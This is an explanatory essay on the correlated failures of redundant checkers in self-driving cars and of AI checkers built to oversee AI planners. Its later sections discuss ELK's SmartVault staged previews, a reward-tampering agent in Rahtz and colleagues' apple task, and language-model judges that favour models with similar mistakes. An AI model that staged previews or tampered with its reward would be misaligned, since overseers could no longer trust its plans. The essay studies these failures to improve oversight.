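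Automatic checks can combine sensors so that they keep working when one fails. Zhang and colleagues' method relies mainly on lidar, so its average precision stayed above 33 when they blacked out all eight cameras, compared with 35.7 normally. A person finds it harder to switch between sensors. In a dust storm, Aurora's software gives more weight to radar, so the rendered scene could contain vehicles that the reviewer cannot find in the video. The reviewer would then have to trust the rendering without being able to check it, even though checking matters most in such conditions.

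Video can also show less than a person at the scene would see, as the dark footage from Tempe did. Each camera used by Kuczma and colleagues spread 960 pixels across 84 degrees, so a pedestrian 50 metres away appears about five pixels wide. Good eyesight resolves detail roughly five times finer. Boxes overlaid on the video help people interpret it, but they also direct attention to objects the software has already detected, so a display meant for checking should let the reviewer switch them off.

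A learned end-to-end planner may have no object list to compare with the video, and it may use radar signals or patterns across several cameras that no person can read. To test afterwards whether a pedestrian affected the plan, an engineer can edit the pedestrian out of a recording and run the network again. If the planned path stays the same, the pedestrian probably had no influence on it.

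## Checking a plan against a second world model

Software can also test a plan by simulating it before the car acts, but the errors it can find depend on the world model used in the simulation. A simulation in the planner's own model starts from the same estimate of the street and predicts what happens next by the same rules. If that estimate omits the child behind the parked van, the simulated car passes the van safely every time the software runs the test.

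Re-running a plan this way still catches some faults, because planners take shortcuts. To save time, a planner might check for collisions only every half-second. A car at 17 mph covers about 12 feet between those checks, so it could clip the corner of the van without the planner detecting it. A simulation with finer steps would catch this. A separate program can also check the path against fixed rules, such as the speed limit. In both cases, the model already contains the information needed for the check.

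Re-running a plan in the same world model is biased towards approval, because the planner chose the plan for its high score in that model. The re-run repeats any overestimate, while a second model with unrelated errors would have no particular tendency to overrate the same plan. The second model helps less if the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes, because the planner then tends to find plans that both models overrate.

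A second model can differ from the planner's in its sensors, training data or method. On the *Royal Majesty*, the alarm compared two position estimates that used the same sensors, while Loran-C was separate from both. Most pairs of models overlap in part.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of two models misses 1 in 1,000 hazards. If the misses are independent, both models miss 1 hazard in a million. But if a tenth of each model's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as thick fog, both miss about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

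Reliability engineers call this calculation the *beta-factor model*. It splits a component's total failure probability *Q* into a part with its own causes and a part, β, with causes that it shares:

*Q* = (1 − β)*Q* + β*Q*

Two components then fail together with probability

*P*(both) = β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Hazards that both models miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
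| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when β is 1 per cent, shared causes account for about nine-tenths of the joint misses. Re-running a plan in the planner's own model corresponds to the bottom row, at least for hazards missing from that model.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains in a handbook for analysts that in the beta-factor model, a shared cause disables every component in a group at once. Analysts of nuclear plants usually prefer a more detailed model that includes causes that disable only some of the components. The two models are the same when a group has only two components.

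The handbook also gives an example of how hard it is to separate two systems completely. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some water pumps driven by electric motors and others by turbines, so that a fault in one kind of drive would not stop them all. In 1998 both kinds failed because of their packing, a part they had in common. Two world models can likewise have different neural networks but share a clock, map or camera mounting.

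β can also vary from one kind of hazard to another. A camera and a radar on the same car might share few misses in glare, but if the van blocks both, they both miss the child. A second model would need a different viewpoint to find her, such as a roadside camera.

### Why separately built programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even when they have no faulty part in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. The average of θ over all inputs is *Q*, the failure rate of a typical program. Two programs chosen at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)², and averaging that over the inputs gives

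*P*(both) = *Q*² + Var(θ)

Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across inputs, is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1 per cent of hazards are hard to detect, and each separately built detector misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each detector then misses 1 hazard in 1,000. Two such detectors both miss 1 per cent of the hard hazards, or 1 hazard in 10,000 overall. A β of 10 per cent gives the same result, even though these detectors share only the street they observe.

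Adding more programs helps less than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, five programs that decide by majority vote fail about a hundred times less often than a single program. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. On inputs that most programs get wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

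Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

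The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one California program failed all of those too. If the two had failed independently, they would have shared less than one failure on average.

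About half of the 45 faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, some programmers forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees. Each programmer could easily make this mistake alone, so keeping them apart did not prevent it.

The programs were short, and most were written by people with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is pointless. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls their main finding, correlated failure, a robust result that several experiments have replicated, including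 some sponsored by NASA and the nuclear industry.

Knight and Leveson also took care to remove errors from the specification, because every version would have inherited them. If two separate teams had followed Uber's 2018 design, which did not account for jaywalking, both would probably have built software that failed to predict the Tempe crossing.

Cost used to limit this approach, since writing several versions costs several times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But if the same language model writes every version, the mistakes it tends to make are likely to appear in all of them.

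### What learned detectors miss together

Evidence on neural networks that recognise images points the same way. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks. If each fails with probability *Q*, both fail with probability

*P*(both) = *Q*² + ρ*Q*(1 − *Q*)

The term with ρ plays the same role as the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. For two networks that recognise handwritten letters, ρ was 0.71 when both had trained on the same images, whether or not their designs differed. Training them on separate images reduced ρ to 0.58, but each network was then slightly less accurate. By the formula with ρ, the two networks fail together on about 6.5 per cent of letters in either case, so the lower correlation did not reduce their joint failures.

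Training the networks specifically to make different mistakes could push the correlation below 0.3, but with a similar loss of accuracy, from an average of 91 per cent to 72. Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better, with a correlation of about 0.25. These were small networks and toy images, and the different views stood in for different sensors, so we can't use the figures to estimate how correlated the errors of a real camera and lidar would be.

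Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested larger detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector made errors (misses or false detections) on about 19 per cent of objects. Five different detectors given the same image all made errors together on about 4 per cent. Running one detector on slightly different views from five cameras across the front of the car helped less, with errors in all five views on about 10 per cent of objects.

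The choice of detectors also mattered. The best pair, which had different designs, erred together on 7 per cent of objects, at least 1.8 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Two detectors from the YOLO family erred together on 16 per cent, at least 3.8 times the expected rate.

Some pedestrians seem to be hard for detectors in general to spot. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared several pedestrian detectors and found that detection suffered most when something, typically a vehicle, hid the lower body. All of the detectors also missed people significantly more often when their legs were together, and someone standing like that may be waiting to cross. A second detector is therefore likely to be weak at detecting some of the same pedestrians as the first, including those partly hidden by a parked van.

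A second model can still find many of the misses without producing its own list of objects. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes software that compares a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and rejects images where the two don't match. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the images the software accepted, compared with 64.3 per cent without the check, but it still missed about one person in six.

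### Proving that two models fail separately

Manufacturers would like to assume that two perception systems fail independently because it makes testing far easier. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, under their most favourable assumptions, proving a single system safe enough by direct testing would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. If two systems fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so each needs to be only moderately reliable and about 52 million images would be enough.

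A correlation of just 0.01 between the two systems' errors raises the requirement to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough to justify the smaller test takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* reaches the same conclusion about extremely reliable software, for which experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

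A developer can still roughly estimate β as the share of one model's known misses that the other also misses. If the second model catches 90 of 100, it is clearly worth having. But 100 known misses are too few to tell whether β is 10 per cent or 5 per cent, and they leave out hazards that both models missed and nobody noticed.

### Correlated errors in language models

A developer might instead ask a language model from one company to check plans written by a model from another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of over 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

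Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for company and design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

These figures measure whether wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong together. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a plan is safe, two wrong answers always match, so the number of joint errors is what counts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA that covers both:

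κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that two models agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose two checkers are each right about 90 per cent of plans. If they were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, and both are wrong about 5 per cent of plans instead of the 1 per cent expected if they were independent. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer.

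Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. When nine models judged the written answers of others, they gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. For example, a Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model above a Llama model that was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

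It isn't clear why better models make more similar mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would point to harder questions, but these accounted for little of the trend. The models in both studies are also well behind today's, and answering exam questions is different from spotting a missing hazard in a plan. Still, the trend suggests that a more capable checker will be more accurate but less independent of a capable planner.

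### Checkers in working systems

One common design puts a simple checker beside a complex planner. In control engineering's *Simplex architecture*, a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine while a simpler, verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state it could not recover from. Koopman describes a similar arrangement for automated vehicles as a *doer* and a *checker*. The doer can be a complicated learned planner, and the checker blocks unsafe plans and starts a safe stop.

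Engineers have to prove only the checker correct, which is much easier because it is a small program. But the proof covers only what the checker does with its inputs, so a checker that reads the planner's object list will miss any object the list omits. Volvo's factory braking system, which was inactive during the Tempe crash, would not have depended on that list because it had its own sensors and software.

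*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, shows the same dependence. One rule sets the minimum gap to a vehicle ahead:

*d* = *v*<sub>1</sub>*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*<sub>1</sub> + *at*)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>2</sub>² / 2*B*

Here *v*<sub>1</sub> is the speed of the car behind and *v*<sub>2</sub> is the speed of the vehicle ahead. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car behind accelerates at *a* during its response time *t* and then brakes at only *b*, while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible, at *B*. If both are travelling at 30 mph, *t* is half a second, and *a*, *b* and *B* have illustrative values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be about 22 metres.

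The formula is sound if its inputs are right. If perception places the vehicle ahead 10 metres too far away, the checker accepts a real gap of 12 metres. If perception misses the vehicle, the checker has no gap to calculate. RSS also has a rule requiring caution where the view is limited. This rule could slow the car beside the van, provided the model marks the ground behind the van as unseen.

Mobileye builds two separate world models, one from cameras alone and one from radar and lidar. Each is meant to be good enough to drive with. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) contrasts this kind of design with the more common one, which fuses all the sensors into a single model. A fused system may have overlapping sensors, but if it needs all of them to build an accurate model, mud on one camera lens can make the model inaccurate.

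Separate channels can miss hazards that a fused system would detect. A faint shape in the camera image and a weak radar echo might each be too uncertain to count as a detection, but a fused system could combine them and find the pedestrian. Suppose two separate channels each miss 1 in 1,000 hazards and β is 10 per cent, so together they miss 1 in 10,000. If fusing the same sensors gives one model that misses only 1 in 20,000, the fused car is safer, even though it has no second model to check the first. The choice depends on measured miss rates. A car could also use a fused model for planning and a separate one for checking.

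Some faults affect both designs. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a calibration error can shift the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears healthy, and that software can freeze or delay the data before it reaches the model. If both channels rely on the same calibration or clock, they may report the same wrong position.

### When the two models disagree

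A second model is useful only if the system can respond sensibly when the models disagree. Knight and Leveson mention two older systems that had a safe response. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signal-control programs and turned the lights red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their results differed too much, since the crew could still land safely without it. A car can usually slow down, but stopping suddenly on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash.

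The rule for combining the models determines which kind of error becomes more common. Suppose each model misses 1 in 1,000 hazards and falsely reports a hazard once every 1,000 miles, and β is 10 per cent. If the car brakes whenever either model reports a hazard, it misses 1 hazard in 10,000 but may brake wrongly about twice as often as with one model. If it brakes only when both report a hazard, false braking becomes rare, but it misses about 19 hazards in 10,000, nearly twice as many as with one model.

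Disagreements can also be common. In Nagao and Machida's simulation, at least one of the five detectors was wrong about 37 per cent of objects, though all five were wrong about only 4 per cent. A car that slowed for every disagreement would make little progress, and a reviewer alerted to each one would soon ignore the alerts.

A better rule accounts for each model's reliability in the current conditions. Suppose 1 path in 100 contains a hazard. The radar detects 95 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of safe paths, while the camera never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that the two sensors err independently of each other, both on hazardous paths and on safe ones. If the radar reports a hazard and the camera reports none, the chance of a real hazard is about 0.5 per cent in good light, when the camera misses only 1 per cent of hazards. In glare, when the camera misses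 half of them, the chance is about 19 per cent. The same disagreement might therefore justify slowing slightly in good light and braking firmly in glare.

To use such a rule, developers need to know which sensor tends to fail on which objects. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore measures disagreements between camera and lidar detectors one object at a time and relates them to each object's attributes. An average score for each detector would hide those differences.

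A disagreement between the two models shows a human reviewer where to look. A preview could mark the spot where the radar detected something and the camera did not, so the reviewer would not have to search the whole scene.

### The dispute over Tesla's cameras

Tesla took the opposite approach when it removed radar and relied on cameras. In messages that Electrek published, Musk argued that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise", and that a car was more likely to be safe without radar. He accepted that high-resolution radar would improve on vision alone, but said none existed when Tesla made the decision. Electrek's editor replied that it did exist, and reports that Musk did not respond to this.

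A second sensor such as radar can make a car's decisions worse only because real software, unlike a perfect reasoner, doesn't always ignore the sensor when it adds nothing useful. For example, a large metal plate on the road can produce a misleading radar echo, and software that gives the echo too much weight will brake unnecessarily. Musk's argument is therefore plausible for a poor radar and software that combines the sensors badly, but much weaker for a good radar used mainly when the cameras are impaired.

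Musk also argues that people drive with only their eyes and intelligence, so cars should be able to do the same. Nedelea (2024), in *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving*, replies that cameras judge depth less well than human eyes, and that radar or lidar would provide a safety net until the technology improves. He adds that nearly all other carmakers combine cameras with radar and sometimes lidar. That shows most engineers favour extra sensors, but it doesn't measure how many crashes those sensors prevent.

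The comparison with human drivers also leaves out failures with a shared cause. The driver of a supervised Tesla is meant to be the second check, but low sun, fog and dust impair eyes as well as cameras. Radar is less likely to fail at the same time.

Tesla may already have the data to settle part of the dispute. Its older cars used radar until a software update turned it off, so the company could compare how often the same models missed vehicles or braked unnecessarily before and after the change, if it accounted for other software improvements. NHTSA has asked for the test records behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public.

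## Overseeing AI planners by their predicted consequences

Some AI researchers have proposed that people oversee very capable AI planners much as a remote operator approves a car's next manoeuvre. The system makes a plan, predicts its results, and acts only after a person has studied the prediction and approved the plan. The plan might be a course of drug treatment or a new timetable for a city's trains, so the reviewer would often depend on the preview far more than a driver does.

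### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put this idea to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces his argument, which starts with the example of Google Maps. The program scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The user can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

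Karnofsky calls such a program a *tool* and contrasts it with an *agent*. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the outcomes the action would probably cause along the way and the other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky's best point is that these two steps are already separate in nearly all software, so programmers can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. A tool also has no instruction to win the user over. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect it to deceive the user deliberately. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some and explain why. People could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once experience showed that the tool handled them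 as intended.

Readers of the argument replied that people would build agents anyway, because software that acts without waiting for approval is faster. That has largely happened, and agents now operate phones and websites. The reply is a reason not to rely on developers' restraint, but it doesn't show that a tool would be unsafe.

A more basic problem is that a tool can report its predictions faithfully and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a flood closed a road an hour ago and the map's data do not include it. The program scores the route correctly on the data it has, and the preview shows the user an open road. Karnofsky's design removes one reason for a misleading preview, but the preview still cannot show a flood that is missing from the data.

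### Deciding which consequences to display

One reader imagined someone asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool displays "press Enter for achieving peace", the user presses Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. The joke is a little unfair to Karnofsky, because his tool would have had to describe what happened in between, but it shows how much depends on that description.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, raised this objection, among others, in an exchange with Karnofsky. He imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system with no information that the music matters might not mention the loss. Instructing the system to list every change doesn't work, because every action has an enormous number of effects. If a plan to reorganise a company's computers alters 10,000 files, a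 reviewer who spends two seconds on each will need more than five hours.

Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even a computer that only answers questions may have a spinning hard drive, whose gravity shifts nearby objects by about the width of a neutron. Nobody wants that in a preview, but leaving it out requires a rule about which effects count. He adds that a system far more capable than people might divide the world into parts they have no names for, just as people once did not know that their bodies consist of cells. Its prediction might then contain nothing that translates simply as "the music is gone". He asks whether such a system would share all of the user's values, so that it could "warn you if anything of value is lost".

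Karnofsky answered that ordinary software overcomes this problem all the time. He could make no sense of Google Maps's internal calculations, but he could understand the result well enough from the route map. Yudkowsky thought the comparison too easy. Deep Blue, the chess computer, chose its moves by searching through billions of possible continuations, and he argued that a general planner's reasons would be even harder to summarise.

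Language models have weakened part of Yudkowsky's objection. A current model can easily distinguish a music collection, which a family would miss, from a temporary file, which they wouldn't, so developers could use one to filter a long list of predicted changes. But it might not do so reliably. The commercial models that Hu and colleagues tested left out most of the decisive evidence, even though the instructions asked for it. A filter can also select only from the consequences the planner has predicted, so it can't flag the loss of a music collection that the world model doesn't represent.

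Another reader of Karnofsky's argument pointed out that the tool could predict either what will happen if people carry out the action or what will happen if it displays the recommendation, and these can differ. A patient who reads that a treatment will fail may stop taking it, which makes the forecast come true. If designers scored the tool only on accuracy, this forecast would score well.

### Judging imagined behaviour in advance

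Approving every plan takes a lot of a person's time. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed collecting the judgements beforehand. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The system learns a world model from recorded behaviour.
2. It uses the model to generate short imagined episodes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
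3. Several neural networks, together called the *reward model*, learn to predict the person's labels.
4. The system generates new episodes that should be especially informative, and the person labels those too, until they are satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. The system then acts in the real environment, planning with both models.

To pick an informative episode τ, the system maximises

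*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ)

Here *J* measures how useful a label would be, *p* is how probable the episode is according to the world model, and λ sets how strongly to favour realistic episodes. ReQueST uses four versions of *J*, which favour episodes on which the networks disagree, episodes unlike any the person has seen, episodes with the highest predicted reward, and episodes with the lowest. The high-reward episodes matter most for oversight, because they show the person what the system currently rates highly while there is still time to correct it.

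The method worked in a simple navigation task, where a dot had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. Early on, the reward model wrongly rated positions beyond the goal as good. The imagined episodes went to those positions, the user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared. In the end the reward model classified every unsafe position correctly and the dot never entered the trap. Two comparison systems, which could collect labels only for positions they visited, never learned about the trap and failed in 75 per cent of trials.

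The world model, a rule the researchers had written to calculate the dot's next position, did not include the trap. But the rule worked anywhere on the map, and the reviewer was a program that had the correct label for every point, so the planner got the missing information from the reviewer's labels. A real person looking at a dot on a blank map would have had to find out about the trap some other way. In another test, on recognising handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but the model that generated the imagined images had been trained on all ten. Neither test covers a hazard that is missing from the model and unknown to the reviewer.

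In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with real people. Their agent collected up to three apples on a platform with no walls. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform by remote control so the system could learn a world model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each one to show how good or bad every moment was.

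An ordinary learning agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors while exploring. The ordinary agent was better at the task, though. It ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average.

The researchers then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process. The world model now had no example of what happens beyond the edge, but the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors knew what happens to things that go over an edge, and they had instructions to mark down any clip in which the agent came close to one. A reviewer can therefore make up for a consequence missing from the world model if the preview shows its cause.

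This depended on the edge being easy to see. The world model learned by reducing the squared error of each pixel, and its images were only 96 pixels wide, so a thin wire across the platform could have been missing from the clips. It also depended on danger approaching gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens.

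Under ReQueST, nobody approves the plans the agent carries out. The apple-collecting agent imagined 128 random futures, took the first 50 actions of the best one and then planned again. Those 50 actions lasted less than a second, and a person took about 90 seconds to judge a clip of that length, so live approval would have slowed the agent down about a hundredfold. Without live approval, the agent may have to act in a situation unlike any the contractors judged.

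### Planners with built-in constraints

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building the safeguards into the planner itself. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system that searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost, with some of the costs permanently fixed by its designers. V-JEPA 2, the feature-predicting model that moved cups and boxes, belongs to the same line of research.

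In a strict version, the planner picks actions that minimise the task cost *F* of the predicted states *ŝ*, on condition that a safety measure *G* never rises above zero:

minimise *F*(*ŝ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *ŝ<sub>T</sub>*) subject to *G*(*ŝ<sub>t</sub>*) ≤ 0 at every step *t*

For a robot that must stay 2 metres away from people, *G* could be 2 minus the distance to the nearest person. The rule applies to every plan, including plans for situations that never came up in training. A large enough reward can outweigh a side-effect penalty, but not this rule. People could also examine a short list of rules once, with care, instead of approving thousands of plans in a hurry.

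*G* is calculated from the predicted state, not from the actual room. If the prediction contains no person, every plan satisfies the rule, and the preview can accurately show that the plan breaks no constraints in the predicted state. The rule is harder to check with a learned model, because its features have no entry labelled "person". Someone has to train another network to find people in the features before the planner can calculate a distance, and that network can miss them too.

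### Proving that a plan is acceptable

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, proposes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a programme to build these parts, with Dalrymple as its director.

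For a reviewer, this would be much better than a generated video. Experts could read, debate and correct an explicit model, which nobody can do directly with a latent code. The proof would cover every future the model allows, while a preview shows one or a few. A small program can check a proof, so people would not have to trust the AI that found the plan or the one that wrote the proof.

Critics object that the proof is about the model and not the world. Let ε be the proved limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and δ the probability that it is not. Then

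*P*(harm) ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the combined limit is just over 1 per cent. Even if better proofs reduced ε to zero, the limit would still be 1 per cent. The true risk may be well below that, since an inadequate model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof cannot show how far below.

The framework's supporters answer that δ is not fixed. They first propose a conservative model, which allows for a range of possible worlds, so that the proof has to hold in all of them. In the parked van example, the model could assume that a person may step out from behind any parked vehicle at up to 2 metres per second. The proof would then cover the hidden child even though no sensor has detected her, which an ordinary preview cannot do.

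The assumed maximum pedestrian speed would not cover a child who runs out at 4 metres per second. Designers could raise it, but the car would then have to crawl past every parked vehicle, and if they widen the range of worlds far enough, no useful plan will pass. The method also works best for hazards that engineers can describe in advance. They know that people step out from behind vans, but it is much harder to list the ways a new chemical might harm a river.

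Supporters also want the model to output uncertainty estimates, and monitors to compare its predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge. The estimates help if they account for kinds of event the model has no variables for, which is difficult to test. Monitoring helps when errors show up early. For example, it would stop a delivery robot whose wheels were slipping more than predicted. It would not save the porcelain cup, because the cup is already falling by the time the observation differs from the prediction.

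### A diamond that may not be there

Harm can be missing from a preview for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, published in 2021 by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gives an example that helps distinguish them. An AI system called SmartVault operates the doors and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. It searches through possible action sequences and predicts what the vault's camera would record after each. People watch the predicted videos and choose one in which the diamond stays where it is.

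Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The video still shows what looks like a diamond, so even a perfectly accurate prediction of the video looks reassuring.

| Why the preview looks safe | What the world model contains | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing harm: the model has no way to represent this kind of theft | The diamond in its place | Evidence from outside the model, such as a weight sensor |
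| Hidden harm: the model represents the theft, but the video does not show it | The theft and the picture | Interpretability, or training the system to report what it represents |
| Staged preview: the search picks a plan because its video looks good | A plan that results in a picture in front of the lens | The same methods, and choosing plans by something other than the video |

The predicted video is the same in all three rows, so watching it more carefully cannot separate them.

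Hidden harm already occurs in simpler systems. When the Uber car delayed braking in Tempe, its world model placed the woman correctly for a full second, but the car did not alert its operator. *Interpretability* research, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent, could in principle find the theft in SmartVault's model. Researchers could also train a second network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" from those internal numbers.

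Training an honest reporter is difficult because people can grade its answers only where they know the truth. One reporter might describe what the model represents, while another might describe what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers are identical whenever the video is accurate, so both score perfectly if the training examples include only cases that people judged correctly. Their answers differ in the cases where people need the reporter, such as when a picture is in front of the camera.

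A staged preview doesn't require any intention to deceive, though it sounds like the trickery that Karnofsky saw no reason to expect. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 really protects the diamond, one in 100,000 leads to a convincing fake, and the rest visibly fail. If the search picks at random among plans with a good video, about 1 per cent of its choices are fakes. If the thieves get better and only one plan in a million really works, working plans become rarer than convincing fakes, and about 91 per cent of the same search's choices are fakes.

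Karnofsky's tool avoids this as long as its score measures the outcome and not the reviewer's reaction. Developers will find it hard to keep the two separate if they train the system on reviewers' approval or generate plans until the reviewer accepts one.

A second version of the apple task by Rahtz and colleagues provides some experimental evidence about a cruder form of the problem. In this version, the distance between two red blocks determined the agent's reward. The ordinary learning agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high, and barely collected any apples. ReQueST was the only method that learned the task, because the contractors could see the blocks and followed instructions to mark down clips in which the agent went near them. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people cannot recognise.

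Neither interpretability nor an honest reporter can reveal a theft that the model doesn't represent. Even a completely honest reporter would say that the diamond is safe. Interpretability could still help a little, indirectly, but engineers would first have to think of what the model might be missing, such as tunnels. If they searched the model for any trace of tunnels and found none, they would learn that its forecasts don't account for a thief who digs.

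### When the reviewer has no windscreen

Most of the evidence about previews comes from driving and similar tasks, where the reviewer usually has another view of the situation, as a driver does by looking at the road. A person reviewing a ten-year drug programme can't observe its future patients. Reddy and colleagues name public transport systems and sequences of drug treatments as tasks where people may be unable to judge an agent's behaviour meaningfully, even if they watch all of it.

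The preview of an expert plan may therefore show a harm that the reviewer doesn't recognise, which is uncommon in driving. Almost anyone would understand the danger of a child in front of a car, but far fewer people would notice a dangerous interaction between two drugs on page 40 of a treatment plan. Reddy and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to help people evaluate complicated behaviour. These systems could explain the interaction, but if they were trained on the same medical data as the planner, they may have the same gaps, just as separately built language models often make the same mistakes.

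Reviewers could also question the planner. In *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), Yudkowsky's definition of the problem requires that the user be able to confirm that a plan is acceptable by asking a series of further questions. This could expose hidden harm, since a reviewer might ask about something the summary left out. But if every answer comes from the planner's world model, further questions cannot reveal anything missing from that model.

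The comparison with driving is also too pessimistic in one respect. A driver may have two seconds to react, whereas a city council can spend months on a timetable. It can consult drivers and passengers, commission a forecast from people who use different data, and check how accurate earlier forecasts were. It can also run the new timetable on one line for a month and count the passengers. If the forecast for that line is badly wrong, the council has good reason to doubt the forecasts for the other lines.

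A trial like this gives the reviewer some direct evidence of the plan's effects, because it uses real trains rather than the planner's predictions. But it covers only the line and month the council chose. If the danger is overcrowding at a central station once all the lines have changed, the plan could be unsafe even if the trial goes perfectly.
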